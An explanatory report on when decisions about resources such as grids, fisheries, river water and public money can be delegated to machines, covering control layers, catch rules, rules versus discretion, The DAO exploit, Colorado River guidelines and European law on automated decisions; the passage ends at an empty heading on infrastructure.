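# Handing the management of resources to machines: when it is reasonable and where human control must stay

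## What it means to hand a resource over to a machine

Automated resource management is the use of machines to make decisions that people would otherwise make about water, fish, energy, money and other scarce resources. Familiar examples include storm-surge barriers that close when the expected water level passes a set height, formulas that turn fishery surveys into catch limits, and software that buys and sells securities faster than a trader could follow. Organisations have recently begun to give budgets and tools to AI systems that plan their own steps.

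Delegation means giving a system authority to make decisions that people used to make about a resource. A water manager who reads a computer forecast and then opens the sluice has not delegated the decision. If the system opens the sluice automatically based on the forecast, she has delegated it, even though the forecasting software may be the same.

People also handed authority over resources to one another long before computers. From 1927 onwards, US electric utilities formed power pools. Members of a pool cede operational control of their power plants and lines to a common operator, according to the *2024 Energy Primer* from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity in the United States. The operator collects data on what each plant costs to run, and its software works out which plants should run. A utility in a pool has therefore given control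 to another organisation, which has given part of it to a program.

### The electricity grid, from milliseconds to decades

A grid stores little electricity, so generators must produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. In the United States, alternating current has a frequency of 60 cycles a second. The frequency falls when generation is too low and rises when it is too high, and a large deviation can damage turbines or bring down the system. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) describes the controls that prevent such deviations.

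Protection is the fastest. When lightning or a falling branch causes a short circuit, a relay (a device that monitors current, voltage and temperature) trips a circuit breaker and disconnects the line. Relays often reconnect the line after a preset delay, in case the fault was temporary. If the fault persists, the relay takes that section out of service until a crew repairs it. Backup relays act if the fault outlasts a set period, but they cut off a larger section.

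Frequency control is nearly as quick. If a large power plant in Kentucky fails, the frequency dips across the whole eastern grid, from Miami to Toronto. The heavy turbines of the remaining plants resist the change in speed, so the frequency falls more slowly. Within a fraction of a second, a governor on each generator detects the slowdown and admits more steam. FERC notes that all this happens before operators can act. If the frequency still falls very low, relays disconnect groups of customers to save the rest of the system.

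Automatic generation control then adjusts the output of many generators from one central location. The journal article *Examining the Economic Optimality of Automatic Generation Control* describes it as slower than the generators' physical response but faster than dispatch. The system holds the frequency steady within an area and regulates the flows on the lines to neighbouring areas. It divides the area's total requirement among the generators using preset shares, called participation factors.

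Dispatch is the choice of how much each generator should produce. In New England the real-time market repeats the calculation every five minutes, according to lecture slides by Ferris (2026), in *Markets and Pricing*. The slides write dispatch as an optimisation problem, which in simplified form reads:

minimise Σⱼ cⱼ(Pⱼ)

subject to: at every point of the network, generation plus inflow minus outflow equals demand; and on every line, Fᵢⱼ = Ωᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ).

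Here Pⱼ is the output of generator j and cⱼ is its cost, which in many regions is the price its owner has bid. Fᵢⱼ is the flow on the line from i to j. It depends on the difference between the voltage angles θ at the two ends and on a constant Ωᵢⱼ for that line, because nobody can direct electricity along a chosen path the way a valve directs water. Other constraints keep outputs and flows within the equipment's limits.

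Human operators at this layer, working in control rooms, depart from the cheapest plan when reliability requires it. They must also keep the grid able to survive the sudden loss of its most important generator or line, a requirement known as the N-1 criterion. After such a loss, they generally have at most 30 minutes to bring the system back within normal limits and make it able to withstand the next one. A reliability coordinator, an organisation with a view of a wide area, usually has the highest authority over these operations. FERC counts one in the Texas grid, two in the western grid and 13 in the eastern.

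A day ahead, owners of power plants offer electricity at a price, buyers bid for it, and the operator's software clears the market and produces a schedule. The real-time market then handles only the difference between that schedule and what customers turn out to need, which is a much smaller volume. About two-thirds of US electricity demand is in regions with organised markets of this kind.

When the grid is planned years ahead, models inform every step, but officials sign the decisions. Utilities estimate future demand and propose power stations and lines. State regulators approve the investments and the retail tariffs that pay for them, and some states run elaborate planning procedures to decide which facilities a utility should build.

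This division of labour exists mostly because of speed. Instability on a grid can develop in milliseconds, too fast for people in a control room to discuss a response. The need for fast responses is also growing, because data centres can change their demand sharply within tens of milliseconds, according to the science news site AZoM.

### Fixed rules, learned systems and AI agents

A fixed rule is a published formula that turns measurements into a decision and changes only when people change it. The trip setting of a relay is a small example, and the dispatch model is a large one. No operator could solve the dispatch model by hand, but anyone with the formula and the inputs can recompute the result and see which line limit or bid produced it. Fishery managers also use a fixed rule when they set the catch as a stated percentage of the estimated stock.

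A learned system's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by hand. Typical examples are a program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand from years of weather and consumption records, and one that flags benefit claims as suspicious because they resemble past fraud. Developers can measure how often such a system errs, but they often cannot explain a particular output, because the code does not spell out the reasoning behind it.

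An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions with tools, and today it usually runs on a language model. On a grid, such an agent might read the alarm log, run a simulation of the network, draft an instruction to a power plant and, if someone has connected it to the right channel, send it. What it can do therefore depends on its tools as much as on its training. The psychologist Joshua Greene, interviewed by Conn (2017) in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, asked how you "delegate anything without delegating everything." An employer who tells a member of staff to solve a problem doesn't add that they must break no laws and must not spend the company's whole budget on one small matter, because the employee already knows. With a flexible machine, somebody has to make sure that those unstated conditions hold.

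Real installations mix the three. An agent may feed a learned forecast into a fixed dispatch rule, so anyone assessing the system has to examine each part. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, a company that sells such technology, gives an industrial reason for keeping the parts distinct. He argues in POWER Magazine that an algorithm whose answers vary slightly each time may be suitable for drafting a report but is a risk in a process plant. He wants AI to work alongside conventional control logic and operators to keep final authority.

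### How much authority the machine has

The same software can have very different amounts of control over a resource, depending on what comes between its output and the resource. Engineering psychologists use finer scales, but four degrees of control are enough to describe most cases.

A system that **advises** gives information or a recommendation, and a person makes the decision and carries it out. Under **approval**, the system proposes a complete action and nothing happens until a person agrees. This leaves the person with much less to do than advice does, since they only have to say yes. Under **supervision**, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. If the person replaces the system's decision, that is an override. When a system **acts alone**, nobody is watching when it acts, though people may examine the record afterwards.

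Applied to the grid, the vocabulary gives roughly the following picture.

| Task | Time available | Kind of system | Degree of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | Fractions of a second | Fixed rule | Acts alone |
| Correcting a generator's speed | Fractions of a second | Fixed rule | Acts alone |
| Sharing adjustments among generators | Seconds to minutes | Fixed rule | Acts under supervision |
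| Dispatch | About five minutes | Fixed rule, often with learned forecasts as input | Approval or supervision, depending on whether an operator must release each result |
| Day-ahead schedule | A day | Fixed rule applied to bids | Approval or supervision, on the same test |
| Investment and tariffs | Years | Models of several kinds | Advises |

In the dispatch row, the learned system that forecasts demand can have more authority than its label suggests. If its forecast goes straight into the optimisation and the result goes straight to the power plants, no person reviews the forecast before it affects the generators. Someone therefore has to trace where a product's output goes to know how much authority it has, even if the supplier calls it "decision support".

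### What a resource is for, and how to run it today

In 2017 the Asilomar AI Principles proposed that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems, and that the objectives should be human ones. Conn gives the example of a car journey, where most of us let a navigation program pick the route but far fewer would let the car pick the destination, even if it had correctly detected that we were hungry.

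Managing a resource involves decisions about its purpose and decisions about how to run it. For an electricity grid, decisions about purpose include how reliable the supply should be, who pays for that reliability and which customers lose power first in an emergency. Choosing which generator should increase its output at five past two is part of running the grid. In a fishery, the size of the stock that must stay in the sea is a decision about purpose, while this season's catch is an operating decision. With public money, a legislature decides who deserves support, and an office then works out each payment.

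One device can involve both kinds of decision. A relay that cuts off a neighbourhood to save the grid acts instantly and on its own, but engineers chose the neighbourhood beforehand. The first line of the dispatch model contains a similar choice, which is to minimise cost. Anything that nobody has priced into cⱼ or written into the constraints therefore has no effect on the result, whether it is smoke over a town or water that farmers will need in August. Both cases fit Greene's reading of the Asilomar principle, that people do not mind machines making decisions as long as people chose which decisions to hand over.

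### Why the question is pressing in 2026

On July 22, 2026, the US Department of Energy selected 278 projects for its Genesis Mission, a programme meant to double the country's scientific productivity with the help of AI. The teams gain access to advanced AI models, supercomputers and frameworks for building AI agents (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). Many of the projects are in fields such as nuclear energy, chip design and minerals, but some concern the power grid. The grid projects include tools to manage operations, support operators in real time and speed up interconnection studies, which are done before a new power plant or large consumer is connected (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026). Further awards brought the first-year total to 297 projects by October (Department of Energy, *Energy Department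 Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

One of the later awards, worth $14.2 million over three years, pays for a machine-learning model of the US grid. The model is meant to run a billion simulations a day of what happens when new demand joins the network, according to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*. Several utilities and the operator of New York's grid are partners. T&D World's *DOE Selects ASU to Lead Genesis Mission Project for Grid Resilience Initiative* reports that a team at Arizona State University is building a tool to assess thousands of scenarios for long-range planning.

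All this is research, and most of it is at an early stage. Selection did not commit the department to fund a project, and FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes most of the July winners as small first-phase teams. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads a project on AI for decisions in power system planning and operation. The first phase aims to identify promising pathways (PNNL, 2026). In separate work with Amazon, the laboratory is testing AI tools for control rooms under simulated storms, wildfires and attacks. AZoM reports that the tools are supposed to sort large amounts of data so that a person can make an informed decision, which makes them advisers.

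Practical use of AI has meanwhile outpaced the research programme. Grid operators already use it to monitor lines and isolate faults, as RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* notes. Utilities use it to forecast demand and prioritise equipment maintenance. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. That is one person's estimate, but it concerns systems already in use. Walton (2026) reported in *Machine Learning Curves* in December that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection planning.

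AI agents are also changing quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete by how long a human expert would need. The 50% time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that this figure was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added to the chart in May 2026, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, because its tasks do not reliably measure longer horizons.

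These are software tasks, and a control room needs a success rate far above 50%. The trend still matters for anyone handing over authority. A person's approval of an agent's next step used to cover a few minutes of action, but it may cover hundreds of unreviewed actions when the agent works through the equivalent of two working days.

### The order of the decision

The order of the questions matters when deciding on a handover or judging one already made, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

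1. Separate the goal from the rule that serves it, and the rule from its daily operation, so that it is clear what is on offer to the machine.
2. Check which of those decisions law and legitimacy allow a machine to take alone. Good performance cannot rescue a delegation that the law forbids.
3. Compare the machine with the people it would replace, on the same task.
4. Decide where a person must approve, where supervision is enough and where people should stay out.
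5. Set limits on what the system can do, and prepare the simpler arrangement that takes over when it fails.
6. Test the system and hand over authority in stages.
7. Name the person or body that answers for the results.
8. Make sure that people keep the skill, the equipment and the legal right to take the resource back.

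## Separate the goal from the rule, and the rule from its daily operation

Deciding what a resource is for and running it from day to day are separate tasks, as the grid showed, and a rule usually connects them. In a fishery, the goal may be a government's aim for the stock to recover to a certain size by a certain year. The rule for reaching it is a formula that turns survey results into a catch limit. The daily operation is collecting the data, running the formula and publishing the limit. A machine might reasonably take over the operation while people still set the goal, and software can also help design the rule. A supplier who offers "automated fishery management" could mean any of this, so the buyer has to find out which parts are included.

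The split also helps people find the cause when something goes wrong. If fleets obey every limit and the stock still shrinks, the survey may be inaccurate, the formula may be badly designed, or governments may have set the target too low. Each problem needs a different remedy, such as better equipment for a faulty survey or new negotiations for a low target.

### From a survey to a catch limit

Fishery scientists call such a formula a harvest control rule. Take an invented example. When the stock is at or above 100,000 tonnes, fleets may catch 20% of it. Below that size the harvest rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 20,000 tonnes. For an estimated stock B between those two sizes:

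harvest rate = 20% × (B − 20,000) / 80,000

catch limit = harvest rate × B

At 60,000 tonnes the rate is 10% and the limit is 6,000 tonnes. The table shows what happens if the survey is wrong by half in either direction.

| True stock | Survey reading | Harvest rate | Catch limit | Share of the true stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 t | 60,000 t | 10% | 6,000 t | 10% |
| 60,000 t | 90,000 t | 17.5% | 15,750 t | 26% |
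| 60,000 t | 30,000 t | 2.5% | 750 t | 1.25% |

The formula magnifies the error because an inflated B raises both the rate and the quantity the rate multiplies. A reading 50% too high leads to a catch more than two and a half times too large. Fleets would take 26% of a depleted stock under a rule meant to allow no more than 20% of a healthy one. The staff followed the rule exactly, so an audit that checked only compliance would find nothing wrong. An independent sensor might detect the error.

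A cap on how far the limit can move in one year would also reduce the damage. Suppose that last year's limit was 6,000 tonnes and the cap is 20% in either direction. The false reading then produces a limit of 7,200 tonnes, or 12% of the stock. But the same cap does harm when the stock really collapses. If the stock falls to 30,000 tonnes, the formula gives a limit of 750 tonnes, while the cap keeps it at 4,800, which is 16% of the remaining fish. Choosing the cap's percentage means weighing steady incomes for fleets against quick protection for the fish, so the people who set the goal should choose it, even though it is part of the rule.

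### Testing a rule before adopting it

A management procedure fixes more than the formula. It also specifies which data go in and how analysts process them, so that nobody can change the answer by choosing another survey or statistical method after seeing the result. Scientists test a procedure before adoption with a management strategy evaluation, a computer simulation in which the fish, the survey and the fleet are all artificial. In simplified form, one simulated year looks like this:

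survey reading: Iₜ = Bₜ × exp(εₜ)

catch limit: Cₜ = H(Iₜ)

next year's stock: Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ + G(Bₜ) − Cₜ

Here Bₜ is the true size of the simulated stock, εₜ is a random measurement error, H is the procedure under test and G is the stock's natural growth. H receives only the reading I, because real managers can't know a stock's true size either. The computer repeats the cycle over several simulated decades, then reruns the simulation with different random errors and different assumptions about the biology and the fishery.

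Scientists call each set of assumptions an operating model, and some of these models include unfavorable conditions. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna, an intergovernmental body that manages this long-lived fish, includes plausible illegal catches in the models it uses to test its procedure, because a rule that works only if everyone reports honestly would be of little use.

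After many runs, scientists can report how often each candidate procedure reached the target, how much the fleets caught and how sharply the catch limits changed. They then adjust the procedure until it meets the goal with the probability governments have chosen. A candidate that allows larger catches will usually leave the stock less safe, so the final choice can't be left to the simulation. The simulation also covers only the conditions somebody thought to include.

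### Southern bluefin tuna and the exceptional-circumstances clause

The CCSBT has set its catch limits with a management procedure since 2011. The original procedure relied partly on an aerial survey of young fish. When the survey ended, the procedure could no longer run as designed, and in 2019 the commission adopted the Cape Town Procedure, which uses other data, including results from gene tagging. Scientists take tissue from young tuna, release the fish and later look for the same DNA in the catch.

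The goal is a 50% probability that the stock's total capacity to reproduce will exceed 30% of its initial level by 2035. Governments chose all three numbers. The rule is the procedure, and operating it means running a program. At the scientific committee's 2025 meeting, Australia presented a paper on running the decision rule with standalone code (CCSBT, 2025). The procedure produced a limit of 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029. That is 3,000 tonnes above the limit for 2024 to 2026, the largest increase the procedure permits at one time.

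People still review the result. Every year the scientific committee checks for exceptional circumstances, meaning evidence that the stock, the fishery or the data have moved outside the conditions of the simulations. If it finds any, it judges how serious the matter is and then whether to depart from the procedure's result. According to the CCSBT, the committee concluded in 2026 that an unusually high catch rate (fish caught per unit of fishing effort) for 2025 was an exceptional circumstance. A catch rate reading can be too high by mistake, and the invented example shows how much damage that can do. The committee judged the risk to the stock low because the trend was positive, and left its advice unchanged.

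Member governments then agreed to the limit at their own 2026 meeting. The CCSBT reported there that the stock was at 28% of its initial level (range 21 to 37%), compared with 23% (range 21 to 29%) in the 2023 assessment. These ranges overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Projections nevertheless show the stock reaching the target by 2028, seven years early.

Members argued much more about how to divide the catch than about its total. Indonesia sought a larger share in 2025 and fell short (Mongabay, *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin*, 2025). The Cape Town Procedure produces one number for the whole fishery, and the survey data don't determine what Indonesia's share should be. Governments could also write a formula for the shares, but they would first have to agree on what makes a share fair.

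### When the procedure calls for a cut

Members have had little reason to resist the southern bluefin procedure lately, because it allowed the largest possible increase. The western Atlantic was a harder test of members' willingness to follow a procedure in 2025. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted a management procedure for bluefin in 2022. It sets catches at a fixed proportion of the fish in the eastern and western areas and estimates their abundance from a weighted average of several indices, according to the fishing blog One Angler's Voyage (2025). For 2026 to 2028, ICCAT (2025) announced annual limits of 48,403 tonnes in the east and 3,081.6 tonnes in the west.

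The western limit was set above the procedure's figure, which was 2,568 tonnes according to the recommendation that ICCAT (2025) adopted. ICCAT's scientists had examined whether circumstances were exceptional and could not agree. Without a confirmed exception, the procedure's figure applies. But under a tolerance in ICCAT's protocol, a total catch of up to 120% of that figure does not count as exceptional, and the new limit of 3,081.6 tonnes is exactly 120%. ICCAT presented this limit as a 13% increase, which implies that the procedure's figure would have been a cut of about 6%.

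Members can reply that they stayed within a margin that the protocol already contained. The European Union, which took part in the negotiations, complained in a letter that ICCAT had "stretched the scientific advice to the maximum". The complaint has force because a tolerance for catches leaves room for fleets to exceed the limit slightly, and members used up all of that room in advance by setting the limit at the top of the tolerance. Any overshoot in these three years will now count as an exceptional circumstance. The same recommendation commits ICCAT to setting the limits for 2029 to 2031 strictly by the procedure, although members may revise the procedure in 2028.

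### The case for binding rules

Making an exception now and promising to be strict later is an old problem in economics. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), arguing that even a well-informed policymaker with good intentions can get worse results by choosing the best action afresh each time, because other people anticipate those choices. In one of their examples, the government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, and it announces that it won't pay for dams. But people know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the sensible choice, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the dams.

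Their main example was inflation. In a simple version of the model, unemployment u falls below its normal rate u* only if inflation π is higher than the inflation πᵉ that people expected:

u = u* − a(π − πᵉ), with a > 0

A central bank with full discretion is tempted to create a little surprise inflation to gain some jobs. Workers and firms know this and expect higher inflation from the start. Inflation then matches their expectations, unemployment stays at its natural rate, and the country has higher inflation with no gain in jobs. A bank that could bind itself to low inflation would do better. Something similar may happen in fisheries. If fleets expect members of the managing body to loosen an unwelcome catch limit, they have a reason to spend money on lobbying rather than fish less.

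Milton Friedman defended rules for a different reason. He thought central bankers knew too little about the economy to steer it well, so a crude rule would do less harm than their judgment. He proposed that the money supply grow at a fixed rate of roughly 3 to 5% a year, whatever the state of the economy. Monetary policy takes effect after long and variable delays, so a central bank that reacts to today's recession may stimulate next year's boom.

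Pacific bluefin negotiators faced the commitment problem in 2026. A joint working group of the two commissions concerned recommended an interim management procedure with a looser cap on changes in the catch limit for 2027 and 2028. According to the meeting report from WCPFC, the commission for the western and central Pacific, the US charity Pew urged members not to allow such ad hoc changes again and to accept future cuts whenever the procedure requires them.

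### The case for discretion

A rule works only as long as the relationships behind it hold. Friedman's proposal assumed that spending in the economy moves fairly predictably with the quantity of money. In the early 1980s that relationship became unstable in the United States, and the Federal Reserve moved away from steering by money growth. Following the rule more closely would not have restored the relationship. A fishery's rule can fail in the same way if warmer water moves the fish out of the survey area. People can also use information the formula leaves out, such as news that a disease is killing young fish.

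Officials still need not reconsider every result. Both arguments for rules apply most strongly to routine decisions, where temptation and overconfidence recur each season. The argument for discretion applies when conditions fall outside those in which the rule was tested. An exceptional-circumstances clause is meant to accommodate both rules and discretion, but whether it does depends on its details. The southern bluefin clause works fairly well because scientists check for evidence that conditions have moved outside the tested range, and they must judge how severe the problem is before anyone changes the limit. In the western Atlantic, members got a higher limit without any finding of exceptional circumstances.

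Software can check whether a reading lies outside the tested range. Deciding how to respond requires a judgement about purpose, and a legal system may not allow a machine to exercise that kind of discretion.

### The DAO, a fund without an exception clause

In 2016 a group of programmers tried to do without discretion altogether by creating The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. Investors sent ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. Under the terms of the sale, the code took priority over any description of it in ordinary language. The fund took in about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million, according to a 2017 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

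The code had two steps in the wrong order. When an investor withdrew from the fund, the program sent the money before reducing the investor's balance. An attacker wrote a program that responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal. Because the balance had not yet changed, the fund kept paying. On 17 June 2016 the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, into a separate account.

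Every transfer followed the rule as written. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an anonymous letter that this made the withdrawals legitimate. Most investors called it theft, which makes sense only if the fund had a purpose beyond its code. The code also happened to hold the money in the separate account for several weeks, while the Ethereum community argued about what to do. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, a large majority favoured a reversal, though the votes represented only a small fraction of all ether. On 20 July most of the network switched to new software that moved the money to where investors could recover it. A minority refused because they believed the ledger should be final, and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

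So people did override the rule, by changing the system it ran on. Discretion remained, but the fund's founders had not said who would exercise it, on what evidence or by what vote. Thousands of people had to improvise the answers in about five weeks while the money was at stake.

### The Colorado River, a rule with an expiry date

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people. A 1922 compact divides its water between an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). Lake Powell stores water upstream, and Lake Mead supplies the Lower Basin. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages and Coordinated Operations* (2007) tied cuts in the Lower Basin to Lake Mead's level. Each August the Bureau of Reclamation, the department's water agency, projected the level for the following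 1 January, and a table gave the next year's deliveries. Quantities are in millions of acre-feet; one acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.

| Projected level of Lake Mead | Lower Basin total | Cut | Arizona | Nevada | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, above 1,075 feet | 7.5 | none | 2.8 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| 1,075 to 1,050 feet | 7.167 | 0.333 | 2.48 | 0.287 | 4.4 |
| Below 1,050, down to 1,025 feet | 7.083 | 0.417 | 2.4 | 0.283 | 4.4 |
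| Below 1,025 feet | 7.0 | 0.5 | 2.32 | 0.28 | 4.4 |

A city or an irrigation district could look up its state's position years in advance, and no official had to decide during a drought who would lose water. The operation was nearly mechanical, but the trigger was a forecast, so the forecasting model had a good deal of influence over the water.

The design was weaker. In this table the cut stayed at 0.5 million acre-feet however far the lake fell below 1,025 feet. Later agreements, including a drought plan in 2019 and a supplement in 2024, added reductions, but the reservoirs kept falling. The Water Education Foundation's *Milestone Colorado River Management Plan Mostly Worked Amid Epic Drought, Review Finds* reported that the department had also largely overlooked tribal representatives when it developed the guidelines. Ten tribes hold rights and unresolved claims to about 2.8 million acre-feet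 a year, as much as Arizona's normal share.

As that title indicates, the official review of the 2007 guidelines was fairly favourable. The department has more recently judged that the agreements did not reduce the risk enough. Both can be right, since a rule can operate as written and still be too weak to achieve its goal.

The guidelines expire in 2026. An expiry date makes people review a rule, but this one also reopened the bargaining at a bad time, after the lowest snowpack on record. People agree more easily on a rule for shortages before they know who will be short. The Lower Basin states offered some cuts and wanted the Upper Basin to share them. According to KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026), the Upper Basin states replied that they already receive less water because less snow melts. The seven states missed several deadlines, and on 21 August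 2026 the department imposed its own plan.

The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) covers 2027 to 2036 and consists mostly of ranges, which the department calls sideboards. Cuts to the Lower Basin may reach 3 million acre-feet a year, or 40% of normal deliveries. Annual releases from Lake Powell may range from 5 to 12 million acre-feet. The Secretary of the Interior will issue more specific guidelines within these ranges, normally every two years. The department released its environmental study of the plan on 31 July. John Berggren of the conservation group Western Resource Advocates afterward told Aspen Public Radio (*Feds’ plan for Colorado River tries to keep Powell and Mead infrastructure*, 2026) that the department had basically listed "the things that we could do" without settling what it would do in the first two years.

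The department settled that on 21 August, when it issued guidelines for those years together with the framework. The Lower Basin loses 1.25 million acre-feet in both 2027 and 2028, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) calculates that deliveries fall by 27.1% for Arizona, 16.7% for Nevada and 10% for California. If the bureau projects that Lake Mead will fall below 1,010 feet, the department will consult the states about further action, whereas under the 2007 rules a low lake level triggered a cut of known size.

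The new framework also has a clause for extraordinary circumstances. It covers dam safety, public health and emergencies, but also "other anticipated or unforeseen activities", which could include almost anything. Measures under the clause must be temporary and set no precedent. Still, the Secretary decides whether circumstances are extraordinary and chooses the response. That is a much wider power than the southern bluefin scientists have.

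One sentence in that clause shows the danger of executing a rule literally. If the states cannot agree on how to share a shortage, the Secretary will apply existing law, and the assumptions in the department's modelling "shall preclude or predetermine such apportionments". The corresponding sentence about a page earlier reads "shall not preclude". The "not" is almost certainly missing by accident. A reader who knows the purpose of the passage will supply it, but a program that followed the sentence as written would make the modelling assumptions binding, much as The DAO's program kept paying the attacker.

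Nevada sued on 24 August, asking the court to strike down both the ten-year framework and the two-year guidelines. Arizona asked to join in October, but it wants to keep the two-year guidelines. Even though they cut its deliveries most, Arizona favors them because they make the near future more predictable, according to the law professor Rhett Larson in KSUT's *Arizona joins Nevada in Colorado River lawsuit* (2026). The federal government's response was due by 10 December, and a lawyer for Wyoming told legislators that questions about the 1922 compact belong before the Supreme Court, according to Cowboy State Daily's *AG* (2026).

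Even a plain number in the compact has not prevented a dispute. Brenda Burman, who manages Arizona's main canal from the river, said that the Upper Basin had for the first time delivered less than the required 82.5 million acre-feet over ten years. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *CAP joins lawsuit against US over Colorado River cuts*, Upper Basin officials answer that the compact forbids them to deplete the river, and that climate change has depleted it instead. Even with a gauge to measure the flow, someone has to decide what counts as causing the shortfall.

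A program could calculate most of Lake Powell's planned releases for 2027 because the guidelines link them to ranges of lake level. There is no rule yet for the Lower Basin's cut in 2029, so a program could not calculate it, and the states still disagree about who should bear the shortage.

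## Check which decisions a machine may take alone

A program can calculate next year's release from Lake Powell, but the authority that runs the dam needs legal permission to let the program decide. Data protection law gives individuals some protection against fully automated decisions. Laws on infrastructure mostly require that a person be able to monitor the system and stop it, though one requires less. Legislators wrote most of these laws without considering resources such as fish and river water, so the laws don't cover some important decisions about resources.

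### Decisions about individuals in EU law

The best-known test is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers the automated refusal of a loan, but not a film recommendation.

The article makes an exception if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, put their case and contest the result. A public authority normally needs an authorising law, because people who depend on it for their income can hardly refuse consent freely.

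The idea goes back to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated personality profile. When the European Commission proposed a rule for the whole bloc in the early 1990s, it worried that officials would defer to computer output because it looks objective, and so give up their own responsibility.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under the article if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no protection, since the bank often couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to. The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the article applies, but a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a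 fraud score should assume that the article covers it.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to show how different data would have changed the result, for instance that the company would have accepted her with €500 less debt. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

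Article 22 is under revision. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, and the digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states were also reluctant. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains a later compromise, which keeps the prohibition but loosens one exception, so that an organisation could call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

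Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles »* reports that the member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and that Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November.

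Other parts of the package could weaken Article 22 without changing its wording, because people can't contest an automated decision if they can't find out that one was made. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to four past workplace cases. In one, Uber drivers had used their right of access to request information on how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them, and in 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to disclose much of it. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec argue that an employer could more easily refuse such a request under the amendments, for example by claiming that the worker only wanted evidence for a dispute.

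### Germany, France and the United Kingdom

Germany has a stricter test for public authorities. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a binding individual decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Under this test, a machine may set a fee from a published table, but it may not decide alone on a permit that an official may grant or refuse after weighing the circumstances, because the applicant is entitled to that weighing.

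This is close to the difference between applying a catch formula and judging whether circumstances are exceptional. But a legislature that wants to automate a decision can meet the test by replacing the official's discretion with a formula. This harms people whose situation the formula doesn't fit. Tax and social benefits, where Germany automates most, also have separate and looser rules.

In decision 2018-765 DC, of June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. It accepted the law because the authority must disclose that it used an algorithm, the person affected can appeal, and the system may not use sensitive data. The Council also required officials to understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person in detail how it handled their case. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm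 that can revise its own rules without the responsible body's control and approval.

Some learned systems could still be allowed, because developers can train a program once, freeze it and let officials approve each new version. But the duty to explain still applies to the frozen version, and many learned systems would not meet it.

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its restrictions. Since February 2026, organisations may automate significant decisions on most legal grounds, provided they tell the person and allow them to respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so the rules still apply if a clerk only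 clicks through a list of results.

### Infrastructure and essential services

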